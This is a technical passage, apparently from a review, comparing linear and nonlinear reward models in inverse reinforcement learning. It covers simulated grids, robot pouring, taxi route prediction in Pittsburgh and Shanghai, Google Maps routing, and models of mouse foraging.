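For the commuter who makes exactly one stop, linear IRL gave zero weights and predicted all four routes equally often. Subtracting the model's route frequencies from hers gives −1/4 for no stop, +1/4 for each single stop and −1/4 for both stops. The gradient for the weight on the early stop is zero, because the +1/4 from the early route cancels the −1/4 from the route with both stops. Suppose the network also has a hidden unit that computes max(0, a + b − 1), which equals 1 for the route with both stops and 0 for the others. The gradient for the weight on this unit's output is −1/4, so training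 lowers the reward for a second coffee.

Whether the network learns the interaction depends on the unit's initial parameters. If the unit starts as max(0, a + b − 3), it outputs zero on all four routes. Small changes to its parameters don't affect any reward, so its gradient is zero and the network never learns the interaction. With a fixed list of features, the fitting problem is convex, so training can't get stuck this way.

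Wulfmeier and colleagues tested a network with two hidden layers. In their simulations, 30% of the demonstrator's actions were random. On Objectworld, the network eventually matched the Gaussian process but needed more demonstrations. It also showed slightly more overfitting when they added irrelevant colours. They argue that the need for data won't matter for robots that collect it on their own, but that argument doesn't apply when the demonstrations come from people.

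They also designed a harder test, Binaryworld, in which every cell of a grid is randomly red or blue. A cell's nine features are the colours in the 3 by 3 block around it. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. If the two nonzero rewards are +1 and −1, any weighted sum plus a constant is off by at least 0.9 in some cells, while predicting zero everywhere is off by at most 1. A weighted sum explains at most about 5% of the variance in the reward across all 512 colour patterns.

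The network learned this reward accurately, but linear IRL did not. The Gaussian process also did poorly, because its kernel treats patterns with four and five blue cells as similar although their rewards are opposite. Choi and Kim's conjunctions did surprisingly badly. Wulfmeier and colleagues calculate that describing the reward exactly would take 512 conjunctions, one for each pattern. Only the 252 patterns with nonzero rewards need one, but that is still many. A single extra feature, the reward as a function of the number of blue cells, would make the problem linear, but the analyst must know that the count matters.

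In the last experiment, the network received only the contents of each cell as input and had to learn to extract distances and neighbourhoods. With enough additional demonstrations, its performance approached that of the network given the ready-made features. It could not have performed better than that network, because the true reward was computed from those same features.

### Learning from sampled trajectories

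Deep maximum-entropy IRL still needs the transition probabilities and a planner that can solve the whole problem after each change to the reward. For a robot arm that handles unfamiliar objects, the analyst has neither. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimate the model's side of the gradient from trajectories that the robot tries out. Each sampled trajectory τ gets a weight proportional to

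$$\frac{e^{\text{reward of } \tau}}{q(\tau)},$$

where q(τ) is the probability that the sampling policy produces it. Dividing by q corrects for the fact that the policy produces some trajectories more often than others. If the policy rarely finds trajectories with high rewards, a few samples receive nearly all of the weight and the estimate is poor. So the method improves the policy a little under the current reward, collects new samples and updates the reward again.

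In simulation, the method used 20 to 32 demonstrations to fit networks with about 3,000 to 16,000 parameters. Penalising large parameters often did not prevent overfitting, so Finn and colleagues added one penalty for sudden changes in the slope of the cost along a trajectory and another that encourages the cost to fall steadily during a demonstration. The second penalty suits placing a dish in a rack, but not a task in which the robot has to move back and forth. The network removes the need for hand-made features, but the analyst has to supply other assumptions about the task.

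One experiment compared a network cost against a linear cost on a real robot that poured almonds into a cup. The linear cost was a quadratic function of the inputs, that is, a weighted sum of their squares and products. People gave 25 to 30 demonstrations by guiding the robot's arm.

| Cost and method | Successful pours |
|---|---|
| Quadratic cost, guided cost learning | 0% |
| Network cost, earlier sampling method | 10% |
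| Network cost, guided cost learning, policy trained with the cost | 84.7% |
| Network cost, guided cost learning, new policy trained on the finished cost | 34% |

The quadratic cost wasn't sufficient for this task, but its inputs were the gripper's pose and velocity and features extracted from camera images. Nobody tried to construct features for pouring, such as how far the cup tilts before it reaches the target. The 10% result also shows that a flexible cost needs a good fitting method.

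The drop from 84.7% to 34% matters most to anyone who wants the reward itself. Finn and colleagues explain that the learned cost function accounted for the demonstrations only near the trajectories the robot had sampled. Reusing the cost function worked every time on an easier task, placing a dish in a rack. For pouring, they recommend keeping the policy and discarding the cost function, or learning the cost function again whenever the cup moves.

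### Rewards that survive a change of environment

Adversarial methods replace the estimate of the maximum-entropy gradient with a contest. A classifier learns to tell the expert's actions from the learner's, and the learner's policy changes to make this harder. An unrestricted classifier is useless as a reward at the end, because it gives every action a 50% chance of being the expert's once the learner has copied her. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead use a classifier of the form

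$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a|s)},$$

where π is the learner's current policy. A value of 1/2 now implies that f(s, a) equals log π(a|s), so f still contains information about the expert.

That information is her advantage for each action, however, which can become misleading when a road closes. Fu and colleagues therefore make f the sum of a reward and a shaping term:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

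The reward g depends only on the state, but shaping normally depends on the action, because different actions lead to different next states. Adding shaping to a reward on states gives another reward on states only if all the possible next states from each state s have the same Φ. If these equalities connect every state to every other, Φ must be constant, and shaping only adds a constant to the reward. Fu and colleagues use this to prove that if the true reward also depends only on the state, any reward on states that explains the expert's maximum-entropy behaviour equals the true one plus a constant.

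In one test, an agent learned to reach a goal by going around the left side of a wall, then had to reach it in a maze where only the right side was open. Adversarial IRL with a reward that depended only on the state was the only method that consistently succeeded. Another test disabled and shrank two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. The recovered reward was still useful there, though much less so than the true reward. A policy trained from scratch on the recovered reward scored 130.3, averaged over five runs, compared with −58.8 for the policy copied from the intact robot and 315.5 for training on the true reward.

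The network did well here because its reward could depend only on the state. It scored poorly when the reward could also depend on the action. But the restriction can lower scores when nothing changes. On a simulated running task, the unrestricted version scored 1,840, about the same as the expert's 1,811, while the state-only version scored 892. A state-only reward can't, for example, penalize the effort of an action. These tests didn't include a linear reward, but the argument about shaping applies equally to a weighted sum of state features.

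### Classification and a few regressions

The remaining computational argument for a linear reward is that flexible rewards seem to require either repeated planning or unstable adversarial training. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut, 2025) avoids both. Its method uses the fact that, under the maximum-entropy model, the logarithm of the expert's policy is itself a reward that explains her behaviour. A classifier that predicts her action from the state can estimate this reward. The reward gives the right differences between the values of policies in the same environment, so an analyst who only wants to compare such policies can stop there.

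She has to remove the shaping before she can use the reward elsewhere. This requires a further assumption about the reward in each state, such as that one reference action always has a reward of zero. Regression then separates an action's immediate reward from the later rewards it makes possible.

Take the commuter who decides at each café, with a state that records whether she has already had a coffee. A first coffee is worth 1, a second −2, and driving past 0. The maximum-entropy model without discounting predicts that she stops at the first café on 45% of days. At the second, she stops 73% of the time if she has had no coffee and 12% if she has. The calculation has three steps:

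1. At the second café, nothing comes later, so the logarithm of the odds that she stops is the reward for stopping. It is 1 without an earlier coffee and −2 with one.
2. Driving past earns nothing, so minus the logarithm of its probability gives the value of arriving at the second café. This is 1.313 without an earlier coffee and 0.127 with one.
3. At the first café, the logarithm of the odds is −0.186. Stopping there also costs her 1.313 − 0.127 in later value, so its immediate reward is −0.186 + 1.313 − 0.127 = 1.

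In a real problem, a regression predicts the average later value from the current state and action, using records of which state came next, so it doesn't need the transition probabilities. Longer tasks need several rounds of regression, because the later value at one step depends on the values after it. Each round shrinks the remaining error by the factor γ, so the number of rounds needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of observations. Any classifier and regression method works, including neural networks and boosted trees.

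The guarantees assume that:

- the expert follows the maximum-entropy model, with a finite set of actions and a known discount factor;
- the demonstrations adequately cover the states and actions that the regressions rely on;
- the functions available to the regression include the exact target in every round, a condition called Bellman completeness;
- the normalisation is true of the reward the analyst wants.

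Errors in the estimated policy also matter more when the expert looks far ahead, because their effect on the later values can grow by a factor of 1/(1−γ). This factor is about 33 at the discount factor of 0.97 that van der Laan and colleagues used in their experiments.

The assumption about normalisation is the easiest to overlook. If the analyst instead assumes that the rewards for stopping and driving past average zero in every state, the same calculation gives −0.25 for the first stop and +0.25 for driving past the first café. This new reward predicts the commuter's behaviour equally well. But if a diversion takes her off the road before the second café, a planner using the new reward will skip her only coffee, which would have been worth 1. A weighted sum of stops and second stops automatically gives driving past a reward of zero, whereas with a flexible reward the analyst has to get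 that information from somewhere else.

Van der Laan and colleagues compared their method with linear maximum-entropy IRL in three simulated grids and averaged the results over 100 runs. They gave both methods the true transition probabilities. The table shows the correlation between the true and inferred differences in value between actions.

| Grid | Method | Error in value differences | Correlation | Best action identified |
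|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4, linear reward | Linear IRL | 0.17 | 0.996 | 100% |
| 4 × 4, linear reward | Classification and regression | 0.13 | 0.992 | 100% |
| 8 × 8, linear reward | Linear IRL | 0.27 | 0.981 | 86% |
| 8 × 8, linear reward | Classification and regression | 0.017 | 0.999 | 93% |
| 8 × 8, nonlinear reward | Linear IRL | 0.83 | 0.561 | 50% |
| 8 × 8, nonlinear reward | Classification and regression | 0.23 | 0.980 | 90% |

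The two methods practically tie on the small grid. On the larger grid with a linear reward, linear IRL can represent the true reward but still does worse, so the gap must come from how it fits the weights. With the nonlinear reward, linear IRL also has bias. These results come from the paper's table, but the paper's text has different numbers for the same experiments. In the text, the correlation for the nonlinear reward is 0.83 for linear IRL and 0.73 for the new method, the reverse of their order in the table. The new method's advantage on nonlinear rewards is therefore less certain than it appears from the table.

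A later version of the paper, which calls the method GenPQR, compares several nonlinear methods on a simulated task with continuous states, five actions and 1,000 demonstrations of ten steps. Most of them recovered the reward poorly. GenPQR's rewards had a correlation of 0.81 with the true rewards when it used neural networks for both stages, but only 0.49 when it used boosted trees for the regression. Maximum-entropy IRL with a neural network reached 0.35. The state-only reward from adversarial IRL had a correlation of −0.01, as one would expect when the true reward depends on the action.

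Computing time is no longer much of a reason to prefer a weighted sum. Planning takes just as long with either kind of reward, so a network adds only the time needed to train it, and methods based on classification and regression don't require planning in any round. Gaussian processes are the exception, because the time to invert the kernel matrix K grows with the cube of the number of stored points. More of the work now falls to the analyst, who has to choose architectures, penalties and normalisations and repeat fits that got stuck.

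### What the weighted sum still offers

A flexible reward gives up convexity, and it also gives up the guarantee that a policy earns the expert's return if it matches a short list of feature expectations. To guarantee that return for every possible reward on states, a policy has to match the expert's expected visits to each state, which on Abbeel and Ng's grid means matching 16,384 numbers instead of 64. When the reward is a neural network, its last layer is usually a weighted sum of hidden units, so if training reaches a zero gradient and the objective has no penalty terms, the model matches the expert's expectations for those units. It then earns the expert's return if the true reward is also a weighted sum of those units, but nobody can tell from the demonstrations whether it is.

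A nonlinear reward is also harder to interpret. A linear reward shows directly how many minutes the commuter would give up to save a dollar. A Gaussian process has relevance weights that show which features matter, but not whether each one raises or lowers the reward, since that may depend on the other features. The 16,000 parameters of a neural network don't even show which features matter. The analyst can map the reward over a small grid, as Wulfmeier and colleagues do, but not over the states of a robot arm with seven joints.

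Flexible rewards are also more exposed to spurious cues, which are features that accompany what the expert wants in the demonstrations but don't matter to her. Suppose the second commuter's lake road was quiet on every observed trip. The demonstrations show that a quiet road with a view is worth five minutes more to her than a busy road without one, but not whether she likes the view, the quiet or both. Under any linear reward, the bonus for a busy road with a view and the bonus for a quiet road without one must add up to five minutes. If the analyst also knows that neither feature can be a drawback, both bonuses lie between zero and five. A flexible reward can give these two roads any values without changing its fit to the demonstrations. The values it gives them depend on the kernel, the penalties or the network's starting point.

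A weighted sum doesn't solve this problem, because it may still put all five minutes on the wrong feature, but it does limit how strange the reward can become on roads the analyst has never seen. Most of the protection comes from leaving irrelevant features off the list, and a good prior can partly substitute for this selection. In Objectworld, Levine and colleagues increased the number of colours to 12 with only 32 demonstrations. The Gaussian process kept performing well, although only two of the 24 distances among its features mattered. However, the irrelevant colours were placed at random. A cue that always accompanies the real cause is harder to handle, because no relevance weight can separate the two until a demonstration shows one without the other.

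## Results on recorded human and animal behaviour

Nobody knows the true reward of a taxi driver or a mouse, so studies of recorded behaviour measure how well a fitted reward predicts held-out trips or movements. Replacing a weighted sum with a neural network has, on its own, improved these predictions much less than one would expect from simulations such as Objectworld.

### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

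Ziebart and colleagues applied maximum-entropy IRL to more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers, collected over 12 weeks around Pittsburgh. They cut the records into about 13,000 trips, discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy, trained on a fifth of the rest and kept 7,403 trips for testing. The reward was a weighted sum of 22 counts, which covered a route's miles in each category of road type, speed and number of lanes, and its turns of each kind.

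The table compares each model's predicted route with the one the driver took.

| Model | Distance shared with the driver's route | Trips with at least 90% shared | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Turn-by-turn model, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Turn-by-turn model, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
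| Maximum-entropy IRL | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

(The table's caption says that the log-probabilities are for withheld trips, but the text says they are for training trips.)

The turn-by-turn model applies the exponential rule separately at each junction, using the value of the best route onwards from each turn. If three routes are equally good and two of them start with the same turn, it gives those two a probability of 25% each and the third 50%. Maximum-entropy IRL gives each of the three routes a probability of one third.

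Every row of the table uses a linear reward, yet the share of trips matched is 6.4 percentage points higher with maximum-entropy IRL than with maximum margin planning. A better account of how drivers choose can therefore improve predictions without any change in the form of the reward. The study shows that a short weighted sum predicts taxi routes better than speed alone does, but it includes no nonlinear reward for comparison. The fitted weights are easy to interpret. Converted into time, the penalty for each additional road segment is 1.4 seconds for these drivers, on top of the penalties for its length and type.

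### A weighted sum against a network in Shanghai

*A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (Zhao and Liang, 2022) compared linear and nonlinear models on 24,470 taxi trips with passengers. The trips were recorded over six days in 2015 in a part of Shanghai with 714 road links.

Their most direct comparison is between two models that choose among the five shortest routes to a destination. Both use the same route features, such as length, number of turns and classes of road, but one scores a route with a weighted sum and the other with a two-layer neural network. They predicted about equally well. With 10,000 training trips, the weighted sum took 13 seconds to fit and the network took 42.

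This result doesn't settle whether the drivers' preferences are linear. Taxis often took none of the five candidate routes, so Zhao and Liang matched each training trip to the most similar candidate. That may have left little for the network to learn. They also suggest the network might do better with more sophisticated features.

Their own model, a version of adversarial IRL with neural networks, predicted significantly better than these two and better than a linear model that chooses one link at a time (p < 0.001). It kept this advantage for destinations absent from the training data, even with only 100 training trips. Training it on 10,000 trips took about five hours, compared with four minutes for the linear link-by-link model.

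But the adversarial model also had different inputs, including the remaining distance to the destination, the number of turns still to come and information about neighbouring links. The linear link-by-link model had only the features of the links and turns themselves, and took the destination into account through planning. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from a nonlinear reward.

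The additional inputs also make the learned reward harder to interpret. A driver might have a real preference for avoiding small streets except near the destination. But a reward for getting closer to the destination may be little more than shaping, which guides the learner without reflecting a preference between routes. Zhao and Liang found that standard adversarial IRL, without information about the destination, could produce routes that looped without ever arriving.

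Behavioural cloning, which learns no reward, did about as well as their model on new destinations when it had 10,000 training trips. With 100 or 1,000 trips, it did much worse than the other models. So learning a reward helped most when data were scarce, and good predictions from plentiful data are weak evidence that a model has found the right reward.

### Features and networks in Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, compared reward forms on a far larger scale, with two weeks of trips taken using the app's navigation. They tested these forms in nine metropolitan areas, including Cairo, Cologne, Manila and Orlando, before training a worldwide model. The features of each road segment included its predicted travel time, length, surface, speed limit and type.

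The linear reward had a separate set of weights for each region, about 3,900 worldwide. The neural network had 144,000 parameters. A "sparse" reward had 360 million, one for every road segment, with a penalty on the parameters' absolute values. All three started from the same baseline of predicted travel time plus hand-set penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The table shows the results for driving in the nine areas with the algorithm that Barnes and colleagues introduced. The algorithm assumes that a driver chooses somewhat randomly over the next few turns and then follows the best route.

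| Reward | Exact route matches | Overlap with the driver's route | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time only | 40.34% | 65.66% | – |
| Travel time and hand-set penalties | 42.74% | 68.23% | – |
| Linear | 45.52% | 69.65% | 3.93 |
| Neural network | 46.26% | 69.55% | 3.59 |
| One weight per segment | 49.26% | 70.95% | 26.75 |
| Neural network plus one weight per segment | 50.30% | 70.86% | 2.88 |

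Learning the linear weights raised exact matches by 2.8 points over the hand-set baseline. Replacing the weighted sum with a network added another 0.7 points but slightly reduced the overlap. The reward with one weight per segment matched 3.7 points more trips than the linear reward. Across this algorithm and three others, the network changed the linear reward's exact matches by −0.03 to +0.9 points, while the per-segment reward raised them by 3.7 to 6.1 points.

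The per-segment reward is still a weighted sum, with one indicator feature for each road segment, so most of the gain over the ordinary linear reward came from adding features. To save computing time, Barnes and colleagues merged some road segments and added up their features, which is exact for a linear reward but only approximate for a nonlinear one. This may have slightly reduced the network's accuracy, but merging had almost no effect on accuracy when they tested it, so it probably doesn't explain the difference.

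The ranking changes if one needs probabilities, for instance to forecast traffic. The per-segment reward has by far the worst log-likelihood. Its most probable route is often correct, but it gives far too little probability to the other routes that people take. The network has a clearer advantage over the linear reward on this measure, and the combination scores best.

In one example from Nottingham, the map data marked a road as private property because it has a gate, but the gate is never closed. The baseline therefore sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. The sparse reward corrected this with a large bonus on the gated segment. Drivers presumably had no special liking for that road, so this per-segment weight compensates for an error in the features rather than reflecting their preferences.

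The paper reports a 15.9% relative increase in route accuracy worldwide over the hand-set baseline, from about 43% of trips matched exactly to about 50%. The relative gain in the nine metropolitan areas was 17.7%, so extending the model to the whole world did not raise its accuracy. Accuracy also hardly varied with the size of a region's road network. Scale mattered because it made it possible to give each segment its own weight, which can be estimated only if people have driven on or around that segment. The training used 110 million trips, compared with fewer than 2,000 for the 22 weights in Pittsburgh.

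Two features of the data may make the per-segment reward look better than it is. The training and test trips came from the same two weeks, so roadworks that lasted the whole period would look like a stable dislike of the affected segments. Some people were also presumably following the app's suggestion rather than their own preference. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their model will learn some rewards that don't reflect what users want.

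### Memory in mice

The mouse studies test whether a reward needs memory or several goals. They give each state or action its own reward, so they don't test whether a feature of the current state is missing.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed the behaviour of ten thirsty mice that moved freely for seven hours in a dark labyrinth with 127 locations. A port at one location gave water at most once every 90 seconds. A reward for being at the port would therefore keep a mouse there when it should leave, unless the reward also depended on whether the mouse had just been there.

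Their model assumes that a mouse switches between hidden goals, each with its own reward. They made the switches depend on the mouse's location, and the reward depend on its previous location as well as its current one. They fitted the model to 80% of 238 sequences of 500 moves each and tested it on the rest. Both additions increased the log-likelihood of the test sequences. Letting the reward depend on three or four locations increased it further, but hardly changed which goal the model assigned to each move.

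The best fit with two locations had three goals, which Ke and colleagues call water, home and explore. The model placed a high reward at the water port and at the entrance without information about where either was. Under the explore goal, the reward was 0.7 for coming to the port from elsewhere, 1.0 for leaving it and 0.4 for staying there. These values match the 90-second rule, which supports the model.

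But a mouse may instead leave the port because it has stopped looking for water, in which case the reward for each goal needs no memory. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) built such a model for the same mice in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*. A small recurrent neural network summarises the events so far to determine how likely each goal is, and each goal has an ordinary Markov reward.

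With three goals, their model had a held-out log-likelihood of −0.65 per move, compared with −0.73 for Ke and colleagues' model with two locations. This means that the typical probability of the mouse's actual move was about 52% under the first model and 48% under the second. With a single goal, it was 42%. Switching and memory together therefore clearly improve the fit, but the data don't show whether the memory belongs in the reward or in the switching. A weighted sum can also allow for changing goals if the features stay fixed and their weights vary over time, as in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs* (2025).

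The comparison between −0.65 and −0.73 warrants caution. At each move, Sheng and colleagues' network receives the current location and the action taken there. If they calculated the held-out scores with the same inputs, the network selected a goal after receiving the action that the goal was supposed to predict. Having more goals would then make it easier to find one that fits the action. The log-likelihood kept rising as they added goals, from −0.65 with three to −0.52 with six, though they describe the scores as levelling off from four. The fit alone would have favoured more than three goals, but they chose three partly because the task has only two explicit events, drinking and going home.

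Adding memory to the reward didn't always improve the fit. Ke and colleagues also studied mice in an empty arena, using 159 sequences of behaviours such as grooming, sniffing and running. A reward that depended on the previous behaviour as well as the current one lowered held-out log-likelihood. They suggest that these sequences may have no longer-range memory, but also that their preparation of the data may be responsible. They had dropped the rarer behaviours and merged repeats, so the time between consecutive entries varied widely. If that explanation is right, the lower score is weak evidence about whether the mice's behaviour depends on memory.

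Longer histories also multiply the number of states, and there may be too little data to cover them. In a task where mice choose between two water spouts, *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) defines the state by the choices and outcomes of recent trials, and attributes its difficulty with longer histories to too few demonstrations.

The experimenters in the arena study also recorded dopamine, a chemical messenger that carries reward-related signals in the brain, which gives a measurement related to reward that doesn't come from behaviour. The taxi studies have no such measurement. For the five goals in Ke and colleagues' best model, the correlations between inferred rewards and average dopamine levels were 0.40, 0.04, 0.18, 0.48 and 0.27. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.3 between average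 inferred reward and average dopamine in the same experiment. Even a correlation of 0.48 accounts for only 23% of the variance, so the dopamine data give modest support for the inferred rewards, and none for the goal with a correlation of 0.04.

### Better predictions without a better reward

Held-out data can show which model predicts best under the recorded conditions, but that model's reward may still be wrong, because changes to other parts of a model can also improve its predictions.

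Habit is one example. Suppose that one commuter takes the $4 motorway on 88% of days because she values it 2 units more than the back road. Another takes it equally often out of habit, without weighing minutes against dollars. The same reward fits both perfectly. If a dollar is worth 2.5 units to the first commuter and the toll rises to $5, the maximum-entropy model predicts that she will take the motorway on only 38% of days. The second may keep taking it as often as before. Held-out trips at the old toll would not show this difference.

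Simulated data show that the best predictor doesn't always recover the best reward. Sheng and colleagues built a small grid in which an agent heads for a goal but becomes more likely to give up each time it meets a barrier. Their switching model predicted held-out moves better than a model with a single reward. It also recovered the reward for giving up more accurately, with an expected value difference of 5.60 compared with 6.74. For the reward for reaching the goal, however, the single-reward model did slightly better, with 2.06 compared with 2.40. (The paper's text says that the switching model was best for both, but its table doesn't.)

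In a different simulated grid, prediction and recovery did agree. Ke and colleagues rewarded the agent for entering the water location but not for staying there, and had it switch between water and home. Their full model, in which rewards depended on memory and switches depended on location, predicted best and was the only one to recover the rewards accurately. The simulation met that model's assumptions exactly, but nobody can verify that a mouse's behaviour does.

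A test under new conditions would be more informative. Barnes and colleagues applied each region's reward to other regions, and accuracy fell. They attribute this to local preferences, but differences in the quality of the map data could have the same effect. Zhao and Liang removed a link from their map and examined how the predicted routes changed. No taxi had driven on the altered network, so they couldn't compare the predictions with real choices.

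### Why the network gained so little

The designers of Objectworld and the simulated highway built interactions into the reward. Road data may contain fewer interactions, or the features may already account for them. Predicted travel time, for example, comes from a separate model of historical traffic, so much of the nonlinearity is in the feature before anyone fits a weight. But in both the field data and the simulations, leaving out something relevant does real damage, as with the gate in Nottingham.

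Interactions can also exist without affecting the usual scores. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, a companion paper on the Pittsburgh taxis, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) asked 21 students which of seven routes they would take between two familiar places under six conditions, including rush hour, midnight and just after snow. Only six students chose the same route every time, so for most of them the value of a route depended on the conditions.

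Although students changed routes between conditions, one route came first or tied for first under all six, with 42 of the 126 answers. A model that always predicts this route is right a third of the time. A model that uses the conditions can't do better unless it also uses the driver's identity, because the students' changes largely cancelled out across the group. A nonlinear reward could therefore describe each student much better and still be no more accurate when fitted to all of them together. Log-likelihood might show some of the difference. Fitting each driver separately would show more, but it would require enough trips from each driver under each condition.
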